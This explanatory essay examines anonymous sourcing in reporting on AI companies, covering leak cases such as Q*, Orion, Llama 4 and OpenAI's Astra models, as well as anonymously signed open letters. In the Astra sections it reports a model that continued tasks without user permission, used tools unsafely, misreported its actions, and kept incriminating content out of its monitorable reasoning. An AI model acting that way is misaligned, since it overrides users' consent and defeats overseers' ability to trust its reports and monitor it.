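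Rules like these reduce errors but do not prevent them. In November 2022 the Associated Press wrongly blamed Russia for a missile strike on Poland, a NATO member, relying on one "senior U.S. intelligence official". The Free Speech Center notes that the first version gave no reason for the official's anonymity, although the agency's policy required one. The agency fired a reporter and reviewed its rules. It allows a single source in rare cases, if an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that nobody could question its accuracy. A senior title alone does not meet that standard, since a vice president at an AI company can be misinformed about a safety test, as the official was about the missile.

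### Two people, one source

The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source for anonymous material, and the older Reuters guide called for two or three. The sources must also be independent of each other, which is harder to establish than their number.

Suppose Owen attends a meeting where the head of research says that Ruth's paper will have to wait until the autumn. At lunch he tells Dev and Lena that "they killed the paper". Dev and Lena separately tell a reporter that managers killed it, and both believe it. The reporter now has two matching accounts, but both come from Owen, the only one of the three who was at the meeting. If he misunderstood, Dev and Lena are repeating his mistake, and their agreement makes it more believable.

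If anyone at the meeting has a one-in-five chance of getting this point wrong, the chance that two attendees whose mistakes are unrelated are both wrong is one in 25. With Dev and Lena, the chance is still one in five, and interviewing everyone else at the lunch table would not lower it.

The reporter can solve this by asking Dev and Lena how they know and tracing the story to its source. The Online News Association advises reporters to try other people who have the same information and may be willing to speak on the record. Here the reporter could try Owen or someone else from the meeting, or check the minutes. Even two people from the meeting may not be fully independent if they have since compared notes, or if both wanted the paper published and lost the argument. Employees at AI companies rely on internal chat channels, where one person's version can reach hundreds of colleagues in an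 afternoon, so "four people familiar with the matter" could mean four witnesses, or one witness and three people who read the same message.

The same caution applies to much larger projects, such as Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025). The book draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, as well as correspondence and documents, according to her interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press. Readers can tell from these figures how widely she looked, but not how many people support a particular scene. She interviewed at least about 220 of the people only once, since only about 40 of the interviews were repeats.

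Hao did this mostly without the company's help. She told The Nerve that OpenAI had cut her off early on, and that her mentors advised her not to "play the access game" because there would always be another way in. In an interview reposted by CCStartup, she said OpenAI had promised to cooperate on the book but never did. NPR (2025) noted that Sam Altman did not give her an interview and that OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

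Reporting without access to a company can leave out the company's explanation, but reporters who depend on access for exclusive interviews have a reason to go easy on the company. Hao argued that AI companies exploit the financial weakness of the press, since many publications rely on scoops to attract readers and subscribers.

### What unnamed staff have said about publishing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes some details, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

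The number of sources varies from claim to claim. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that researchers often had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the model design used by ChatGPT and most other language models. The remark is one person's opinion about a hypothetical case, and the Associated Press would probably not have printed it without naming the researcher.

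Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The company disputed how serious the change was but accepted that there was one, so the central claim is fairly secure.

The rules' effect on DeepMind is harder to determine. Fortune (2026) reported in August that researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work, thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for research-minded staff. Of the researchers and engineers who had left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's questions about the findings. The destinations don't fit Zeki's explanation especially well. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would have had reason to hesitate to join OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage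 had both complained about limits on publishing.

In December 2025 Wired made a similar allegation about OpenAI's economists. Its report, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, is available in excerpts on beSpacific and Briefly, two news aggregators. Four people, speaking on condition of anonymity, said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left in September.

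Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. That message is better evidence than the four people's impressions because he wrote it to colleagues who could have contradicted him.

OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope and that the team conducted rigorous analysis, including of where AI causes disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, addressed the concerns in an internal Slack message, arguing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also "build the solutions". He said people expected the company to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was the leading actor putting AI into the world.

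Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it could still have the effect that the four people described. Suppose an economist finds that AI has halved the hiring of junior accountants. Nobody has a solution, so a team that prefers to publish problems with solutions may delay the paper for a long time without anyone deciding to suppress it. An economist who called this censorship and a manager who called it responsible planning could both be describing the same emails accurately.

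Vague claims like "more guarded" are hard to check. Reporters can read a contract to see whether it bans criticism, but to show that a company has become more guarded, they would need a list of the papers it held back, or at least a count of papers submitted and approved each year. Neither company is known to have published such a list or count.

Reports from the summer of 2026 show how much the support for anonymous claims can vary. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes a Financial Times article about the scientists behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The newspaper combined unnamed sources with its own analysis of job moves, and found that most of the original authors had been reassigned within a year. Other reporters could repeat that analysis. In August, after Demis Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive,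 Fortune (2026) quoted one engineer "familiar with internal reaction" who described employees as "very mixed". This may well be right, but it is one person's sense of the mood among many colleagues. Nobody could check it, and another engineer might have described the mood differently.

### When a company looks for the leaker

AI companies dismiss people for leaking secrets. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 after a leak investigation.

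An investigator usually starts with the article itself. Each detail about a source helps readers judge the claim, and also shortens the list of suspects. Using invented numbers, suppose Ruth's company has 4,000 employees:

| Description in the article | People it could fit |
|---|---|
| "A current employee" | 4,000 |
| "A current employee on the economics team" | 12 |
| "A current employee who attended the June meeting about the paper" | 5 |

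The Associated Press asks reporters to describe sources as fully as possible, and the last description is the most informative, but it would leave Ruth's company with only five people to question. She might insist on "a person familiar with the matter", which could also describe former staff and outsiders. Wired described the four people in its story in a similar way. OpenAI's economic research team was small, so the vagueness may have been meant to protect them, but readers cannot tell from a vague description whether a source is well placed.

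Documents can also identify a source, because companies can check who opened a file or give each recipient a slightly different copy. Reporters who worry about this may paraphrase a memo, but then readers don't see the exact wording. When Vox printed OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, they did not point to any one person because the company had given much the same papers to many departing employees.

Even a fair request for comment can put a source at risk. When the reporter asks Ruth's company about a blocked paper on job losses, the company learns what the reporter knows, possibly days before the article appears, and can start looking for the source. Reporters can reduce this risk by keeping the question general, but the company then has less to respond to and will probably give an equally general answer.

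The investigators may also suspect the wrong person. The three OpenAI researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, whom security staff reportedly suspected, all deny being the source of The Information's report on Astra. Reporters generally cannot clear people who are wrongly suspected, because if they ruled out innocent suspects one at a time, the company could identify the source by elimination. A reporter's silence about a suspect is therefore not evidence for or against the company's suspicion.

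The older Reuters guide warned that in some countries a journalist who refuses to name a source may face a fine or prison, and that some courts may take the refusal as a sign that the source never existed. It told journalists to keep their notes for at least two years in case they had to defend a story, but never to put a source's name in writing.

Leak investigations probably also change who talks. A current employee who is one of five people to know something takes a much bigger risk by talking than someone who left last year, so news stories may come to depend more on former staff, whose knowledge goes out of date. A phrase like "current and former scientists" does not show how many sources are in each group. If six of the seven scientists in the Financial Times story had left before the new rules, their evidence would be much weaker than if six still worked under them.

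### Groups that advise insiders or hold their information

Some workers want advice before they decide whether to tell anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Berlin group that campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders who are unsure whether a problem is serious question independent experts. The group helps them phrase their questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer might ask how many failed tests of a certain kind an expert would consider alarming, without naming the model or the company.

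An engineer who asks an expert about a test result and learns that it is ordinary may drop the matter, while one who learns that it is alarming can go to a manager or regulator with more confidence. But an expert who sees only a general question may miss the detail that makes the case unusual.

Psst, a nonprofit that opened to technology workers in 2024, lets them store a statement or documents in an encrypted "digital safe". They can ask for legal help immediately or wait to see whether others deposit something similar. The idea is that people who would never speak alone may come forward as a group, without having to take the risk of asking around the office to find each other.

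A safe of this kind works much better for widely known problems, such as a misleading exit agreement, than for a safety result that the company has shown to three people. Suppose each person who knows about a problem has a 20% chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least two of them do so is about 62% if ten people know, but only about 10% if three people know.

Matching deposits need the same check as matching interviews, which is to ask each source how they know. Dev and Lena could each deposit Owen's story about the paper, and the match would look like corroboration even though both accounts came from him.

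Going through an intermediary does not release a worker from a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 and Grassley's bill both list who may receive a protected report, and neither list includes nonprofits. A group's lawyers can receive information in confidence from a client, but an outside expert who volunteers an opinion generally has no such status. These groups also exist to support whistleblowing, so they are not neutral about it. If one of them announced that 50 employees had contacted it, the number would be worth knowing, but outsiders could not tell how many had discovered something serious.

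### Settling scores

Critics of anonymous sourcing object that it lets people attack colleagues without being held accountable. The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, published a story in which unnamed people criticised the style of the politician Jody Wilson-Raybould. iMediaEthics' *Canadian Press article misused anonymous sources* quotes the agency's review, which found that the quotations and some other comments were clearly speculation or opinion. The story also failed to explain properly why the critics were anonymous.

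The same thing could happen at an AI company. Teams compete for computing power, promotions and credit, and a researcher whose project lost out might tell a reporter that the winning team's leader is reckless. The leader could not point out the rivalry without knowing who had spoken. Readers are wary of anonymous sources for reasons like this. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68% of Americans said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible.

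Defenders reply that someone is still accountable for the claim. The reporter and an editor know who the source is and can refuse to publish an attack by a rival. The older Reuters guide said that the agency and the reporter are solely responsible for reporting what an anonymous source says, so the publisher, not the source, has to defend the story if someone sues.

This reply is convincing for facts but much less so for judgements of character. A reporter can check "The manager rejected the paper on 3 June" against an email, and the manager can explain the decision, but there is nothing to check in "The manager is afraid of the truth". Under the older Reuters guide, sources could not make allegations or bitter personal attacks anonymously, except for senior officials making newsworthy statements of policy. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative instead makes an exception for people who report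 sexual assault, rape or harassment, and asks reporters to corroborate such accusations carefully before publishing them.

A ban on anonymous sources would favour companies over their employees. A company can give its account on the record through a spokesperson at any time, while an employee who contradicts that account may lose their job. The Associated Press accepts this risk as a valid reason to protect whistleblowers. It also complains that paid spokespeople ask for anonymity merely because being named is inconvenient, and urges its reporters to push back. The objection that anonymous sources can attack people without being accountable applies at least as strongly to an unnamed company official who criticises a researcher the company has just fired as it does to an unnamed employee, because stating the company's position is part of the official's job.

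A person with a grudge can still mislead without saying anything false. Ruth could truthfully describe the rejection of her paper and leave out the two critical papers that the same manager approved that spring. A second source from her team might not mention them either. To learn about them, the reporter would probably have to ask the company, which might refuse to discuss its unpublished decisions.

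## How anonymous claims about AI models have held up

When a reporter publishes a claim about an unreleased AI model, readers usually cannot check it. Later, the company may release the model or publish test results, or an employee may leave and be willing to talk. Outsiders can then compare the claim with the new information. They have been able to do this, at least in part, for six well-known claims. Four appeared in established news outlets, and two in online posts by people nobody has publicly identified.

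### Q* and the letter to the board

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board, before it fired Sam Altman, to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that the new model from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") could, with vast computing resources, solve maths problems at the level of school pupils, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about the model's future.

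In the text that TechCentral republished, Reuters disclosed that it had not been able to see the letter or verify what Q* could do, and that the staff who wrote the letter had not replied. OpenAI declined to comment. One source said the company had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff, but a spokesman said the message had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

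The project was real. A week later Altman told The Verge, a technology news site, that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", which is hard to read as a denial. The research also turned out to matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and Reuters had already reported, again from unnamed sources, that the project behind it was formerly called Q*. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalled that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines smarter than themselves. He called the project "RLSlow" and did not mention Q*, so the link between the two is an inference, though the date and subject fit.

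The claim about Altman's dismissal has held up much less well. The Verge quickly found its own unnamed source, who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full review, and nobody has published the letter.

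The Reuters story called the letter one factor among a longer list of grievances. But its web address, which the forum post *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough* reproduces, contains the words "precipitated by letter", a much stronger claim. The same post says the report "was then refuted". That overstates the rebuttal, because The Verge's source had disputed the letter and its role, and Altman's remark a few days later all but confirmed the project.

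### Orion's smaller gains

In November 2024 The Information reported that the GPT models were improving more slowly. Its evidence included the views of OpenAI employees who had tested Orion, the company's next large model, and so were in a good position to know. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), these employees found Orion better than OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion might not be reliably better than the existing models at some tasks, such as coding.

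OpenAI had said in October that it did not plan to release a model code-named Orion that year. A few days after The Information's story, Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 38% on a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 31% for the existing GPT-4o and 61% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The employees were right that the gains were modest. Their doubts about coding look a little too pessimistic compared with GPT-4o's score, but they were describing an unfinished model and had said only that it might not be better.

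Other outlets drew larger conclusions. The Decoder opened *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* by saying that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling. In *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024), Dataconomy noted that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, and reasoned that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. The Information had been more careful, writing that the basic building blocks were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate. Those techniques worked well enough that reasoning models were soon far ahead of GPT-4.5 in maths and coding, so anyone who took the leak to mean that AI progress had stalled was wrong.

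Leaks about plans are harder to judge. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI intended to launch Orion by December, and Altman dismissed the story as fake news. Orion launched about two months after the reported deadline. The Verge's sources may have been wrong, or OpenAI may have had such a plan and missed it, and the release date alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Two posts with no known author

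Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Within days, someone on a Chinese-language forum claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and to have resigned over it. The poster wrote that managers had suggested mixing questions from benchmark tests into the training data so that the models would reach their targets. A model trained this way can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

As far as is publicly known, no one has confirmed that the poster worked at Meta. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, replied on X that the claim about training on test sets was "simply not true". He attributed the complaints about uneven quality to outside services still adjusting their software to run the models.

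Outsiders soon found a related problem without help from insiders. Meta had advertised Llama 4's second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The version that came second was an "experimental" one, tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. The version the public could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

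Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had not led that team, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him. He had also left Meta by then to start his own company, which may have given him some reason to be critical. But his account fits what LMArena had found.

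LeCun did not say that Meta trained on test questions. His remarks are compatible with both Meta's denial and the wider suspicion that the benchmark results were misleading, since a company can truthfully deny a specific accusation when a similar one is correct. The forum post may therefore have been wrong about the method but right that there was a problem. Its author may or may not have worked at Meta.

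In the second case, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2025. The group argued that the Chinese technology company Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a model by its rival Alibaba, instead of training it from scratch. Reuters could not contact the group or find out who was behind it.

Anyone could repeat HonestAGI's comparison without trusting an insider, because both companies had published their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The group measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of each model and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns, where 1 would be a perfect match. Critics applied the same method to other pairs of models and reported correlations above 0.8 for some that had no known connection. If they are right, a high correlation is weak evidence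 of copying.

Huawei's AI laboratory denied having built the model by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licence terms for the open-source code it used. Soon afterwards, someone claiming to work on the Pangu team posted a long account accusing the laboratory of copying rivals' models on other occasions too. The author gave many details of office politics, but readers could not check them or confirm that the author worked at Huawei. No independent investigation is publicly known to have settled either accusation.

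A reporter who quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee can ask how they know, and can go back to them when the company objects. Nobody had done this for the Llama 4 post. Its author was unidentified, not just anonymous, and could have been an engineer who resigned in protest, a competitor, or someone who had read complaints about the model and made up the rest. Much of the press coverage treated the post as a rumour and led with Meta's denial, which came from a named person.

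A reader should start with much more doubt about an unidentified claim than an anonymous one, because nobody has confirmed that the author was there. Some unidentified claims may still be more accurate than some anonymous ones, and two posts are too few to compare error rates. The doubt matters less when the author points to evidence that others can test. Critics could rerun HonestAGI's calculation without knowing who its members were, whereas the credibility of the alleged Pangu employee's story depends almost entirely on who wrote it.

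### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Journal's story is a weak test of anonymous testimony because its most important claims came on the record from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

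Jain gave a fairly detailed account. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools when that was unsafe. The model also did not accurately report its actions, which OpenAI counted as deception, but it was better at finishing hard tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

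OpenAI's confirmation establishes that it cancelled the release, but the reason is harder to check because the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of a model it did not release to the public. A company also has less reason to deny a story that makes it look careful. A named official would have been much less likely to quickly confirm the story if the Journal had reported that OpenAI was about to release the model despite these results.

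Later headlines differed on how final the decision was. Mint wrote that OpenAI had paused the release, while Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* made it sound permanent. In the article itself, Digital Trends reported that OpenAI meant to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

### Astra's hidden reasoning

The Information's report of 1 September 2026 on the earlier GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI objected to it. The report concerned a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. An ordinary language model passes text through its layers once for each word or part of a word it writes. A reasoning model also writes a chain-of-thought and reads it back. In a looped transformer, a block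 of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything, so the model can do more of its work in numbers that people cannot read.

The story contained several claims, and they have not fared equally well.

- **OpenAI used the technique in Astra.** The company has not denied this. Pachocki complained of "confused reporting", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.
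- **Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.** OpenAI confirmed this two days after the story. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a drop, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.
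- **The technique caused the drop.** OpenAI says it did not. The company told The Stack's readers nothing it had not put in the system card, where it expressed confidence that changes to the architecture were not responsible and linked the drop to Astra's ability to do more without writing out its steps.
- **OpenAI reduced visibility on purpose.** TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) attributes this to reports that followed the original story, and notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) carries the company's reply that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but not by design.

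The dispute over the cause is partly technical. Sebastian Raschka argued in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers does not in itself hide a model's reasoning, and that the reporter might have misunderstood the method. A model that makes more passes through its layers may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model. That fits Pachocki's explanation that better-trained models can do more without writing anything down. But only OpenAI can compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, and it has not published such a comparison.

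Some reactions went well beyond the known facts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the technique "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is more conditional. It argues that the level of concern should depend on how many passes the model makes and how much OpenAI would gain by adding more, which the leak did not reveal. The news is much less worrying if the model makes only a few passes and adding more would not help much.

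The leak revealed the drop in monitorability only two days before OpenAI published it. Its more lasting contribution was to reveal the architecture, which outsiders could not have worked out by using the model. The public still does not know who told The Information.

### Facts and interpretations

In these cases, claims that something existed or happened have mostly held up better than claims about what it meant or why it happened.

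| Case | Claim of fact | Interpretation or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | The project existed: in effect confirmed | It led the board to fire Altman: contradicted |
| Orion | Gains were smaller than before: broadly supported | AI progress had hit a ceiling: wrong |
| Llama 4 | Meta trained on test questions: denied, never shown | The results were misleading: supported |
| Pangu | The weights show a similar pattern: critics doubt the measure | Huawei copied Qwen: denied, unsettled |
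| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release: confirmed | It did so for safety reasons: OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra | Looped layers and a drop in monitorability: first not denied, second confirmed | The loops caused the drop: disputed |

Llama 4 is the exception. The specific allegation remains unproven, but the general suspicion behind it turned out to be reasonable. This can easily happen when someone sees that results look wrong and guesses why.

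The main reason for the difference is probably what a source can see. An engineer who tests a model knows how it did on the engineer's own tasks, but whether it marks the end of an era in AI depends on research elsewhere and on techniques that may not exist yet. Members of a research team also can't easily know a board's motives. The same difference appeared when The Wall Street Journal first reported the three safety researchers' dismissal. Its unnamed sources, as quoted by thezvi, said that OpenAI had parted ways with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the departures at once, but the reason is still in dispute.

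Company responses need the same care. Calling a story "confused" doesn't specify which parts are true. Declining to comment, as OpenAI did on Q*, is weak evidence either way, because companies also decline to comment on false stories. Al-Dahle's reply on Llama 4 was much more informative, because he denied a particular act and would have looked dishonest if an employee had later proved it.

### Why these cases give no accuracy rate

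The share of these six claims that were right is a poor measure of how reliable anonymous claims are in general. All six are famous, and claims become famous for reasons that also affect how they turn out. People remember Q* because it was dramatic and appeared during a crisis at OpenAI, but they mostly forget accurate reports of routine events, such as a three-week delay to a minor model.

Some kinds of claim are also much easier to confirm than others. People can check a leak about a model's abilities within months, once the model is released, but they may never be able to check a claim that managers ignored a warning unless someone sues. An accurate report can look false if the company changes its plans because of the leak. The public never sees the tips that reporters checked and rejected, so published claims are weak evidence of how reliable insiders are without that screening.

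Four of the six cases concern OpenAI, which attracts more reporters than most AI companies and has had many public disputes with its staff. Leaks from a quieter company could be either more accurate or less.

A fair test would begin with every anonymously sourced claim about AI models that one news outlet published in a single year, for example. Someone would have to split each story into separate claims and decide what would count as confirmation before looking at the outcomes. Many claims would end up as "unknown". Leaving those out would bias the result again, since the claims for which companies can most easily hide the evidence are often the ones that embarrass them.

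### How researchers use leaked numbers

Researchers who study trends in AI often cannot wait for confirmation, because companies no longer publish basic facts about many of their models. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of notable models that includes estimates of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Records labeled "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, those labeled "likely" within a factor of 10, and those labeled "speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch explains where the estimates came from in notes beside them.

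GPT-4 shows how a leak becomes an estimate. OpenAI did not publish the model's size. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published what it said were the details. GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token, a word or part of a word, and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

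6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed, which works out to almost the same total. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they all came through one publication, so that does not show they are true. Epoch AI's published estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. OpenAI has never confirmed the figures.

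If this estimate is right to within a factor of 3, the true figure lies between about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵. An error of that size barely matters on a chart of how training compute has grown a millionfold or more. But the estimate is too rough to show whether the model passed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

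Epoch AI's labels describe the likely size of an error, not the kind of source. A figure from a leak and one that researchers inferred from a model's test scores could both be labeled "speculative". Readers have to check the notes to find out whether an estimate depends on an unnamed employee. People often copy only the number into a chart, which leaves out both the label and the notes.

Forecasters handle the problem partly through the wording of their questions. On public forecasting sites, the wording usually specifies what evidence will settle a question, such as an official announcement or reports in credible media. Until that evidence appears, forecasters can raise or lower their probabilities in response to a leak. "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra in October?" is easy to settle this way, but a question like "Is Orion a disappointment?" would need to name a test and a score.

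## Open letters signed anonymously by verified employees

A news leak usually depends on a few people whom a reporter has questioned, whereas an open letter can bring together hundreds of employees, most of whom contribute only a signature. *A Right to Warn* (June 2024), *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) and *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) are well-known letters from AI workers in which some signatures read "Anonymous", followed by an employer's name.

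Readers rely on the organiser who verified an anonymous signature much as they rely on a reporter who quotes an unnamed source. But the organiser confirms only that the person works at the company, while a reporter also asks how the source knows something. Readers therefore can't tell an anonymous head of research from an anonymous recruiter on the list. These signatures are good evidence of how many employees back a request, but weak evidence of what has happened inside a company.

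### How *We Will Not Be Divided* checked its signatures

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes how staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands, which concerned domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Anonymous signatures could also help defeat the strategy, because colleagues could still see how many people had signed.

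The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The employee sent proof of where they worked, using a work email address or a document.
2. One organiser reviewed the proof.
3. The organisers published the signature, either with the person's name or as "Anonymous".
4. They deleted the personal data within 24 hours.

Signatories can prove where they work by replying from a work address. This shows that they control the account, but the message passes through the employer's mail system, where security staff could find it. They can instead send a photograph of a payslip, which avoids that system but is easier to fake and gives the organisers more personal information.

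Using a single reviewer limits how many people learn an anonymous signatory's name, but leaves nobody to catch that reviewer's mistakes. The organisers admitted making some errors. A few wrong entries would hardly affect the total, since removing 20 of 957 signatures would leave 937, but they could do more damage to trust. If a journalist exposed one anonymous signatory as an impostor, the organisers could no longer produce the evidence that the others were real.

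Employees who signed anonymously had to trust the organisers to keep their names secret and to delete them, and had no practical way to confirm the deletion. Readers had to trust the organisers not to invent signatories or accept weak proof of employment. A reader who does not trust the organisers can still count the named signatures, because anyone can ask a named person whether they signed.

### What deletion protects, and why it hides duplicates

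Deleting identity records protects signatories mainly from people who could force the organisers to disclose names. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy task force linked to the Ethereum blockchain, finds that when an operator checks identities for petitions and workplace organising lists, pressure to disclose names falls on that operator. A court cannot make organisers hand over records they have deleted, but a court or a hacker could still obtain the records during the first 24 hours.

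But without the records, organisers struggle to notice when someone signs twice. A Google engineer might sign anonymously using her work email, then sign again a week later with a photograph of her payslip, because she has forgotten or wants to push up the total. Both proofs are genuine, and the organiser who reviews the second has nothing to compare it with, so the organiser would count her as two people. She would also count twice if she signed anonymously and later felt brave enough to add her name. Two named signatures would be much easier to spot, because her name would appear twice on the public list.

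The organisers could keep a scrambled "fingerprint" of each email address instead of the address itself. They would then recognise Priya if she used the same address again, though not if she verified herself with a payslip. But someone who stole the fingerprints and had a staff directory could scramble every address in it the same way and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the scrambling would prevent this, unless the thief also got the key.

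The task force lists several better cryptographic tools, including one called Semaphore. People register in a group, and each can later prove that they belong to it without revealing which member they are. If a member signs the same letter twice, both signatures carry an identical tag, so the organisers can count them once. Someone still has to check that the people registering work at the company, and an AI company is unlikely to supply a staff list for a letter that criticises it.

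### How many signed *We Will Not Be Divided*

By the first evening, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. Axios compared these numbers with the companies' sizes: nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. About one in 1,250 Alphabet employees and at least one in 250 OpenAI employees had therefore signed, although most Alphabet employees do not build AI models.

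The last exact count of signatories in press reports is 957, from 김 (2026), *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*, published in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo on 4 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* also put the total at almost a thousand. Fortune (2026) wrote "nearly 900" on 10 March, probably from an older tally.

The anonymous share is less certain. Engadget reported that roughly half of the signatures were anonymous when the letter had just over 450. At that rate, about 480 of the 957 signers withheld their names, but the share may have changed because later signers could see how many colleagues had already signed and whether anyone had got into trouble.

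### The four principles of *A Right to Warn*

Four of the five current employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* did so anonymously, as did two of the eight former employees. One would expect this pattern if people feared losing their jobs, though 13 signatories is a small sample. OpenAI could not fire the two former employees who stayed anonymous, so they must have had some other reason, such as unsold equity, a new employer or a wish for privacy.

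The letter does not explain how anyone checked the six anonymous signatories. Seven other people signed by name, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Their names give readers some assurance, because all ten would have been embarrassed if a signatory had been invented.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

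- **No bans on criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
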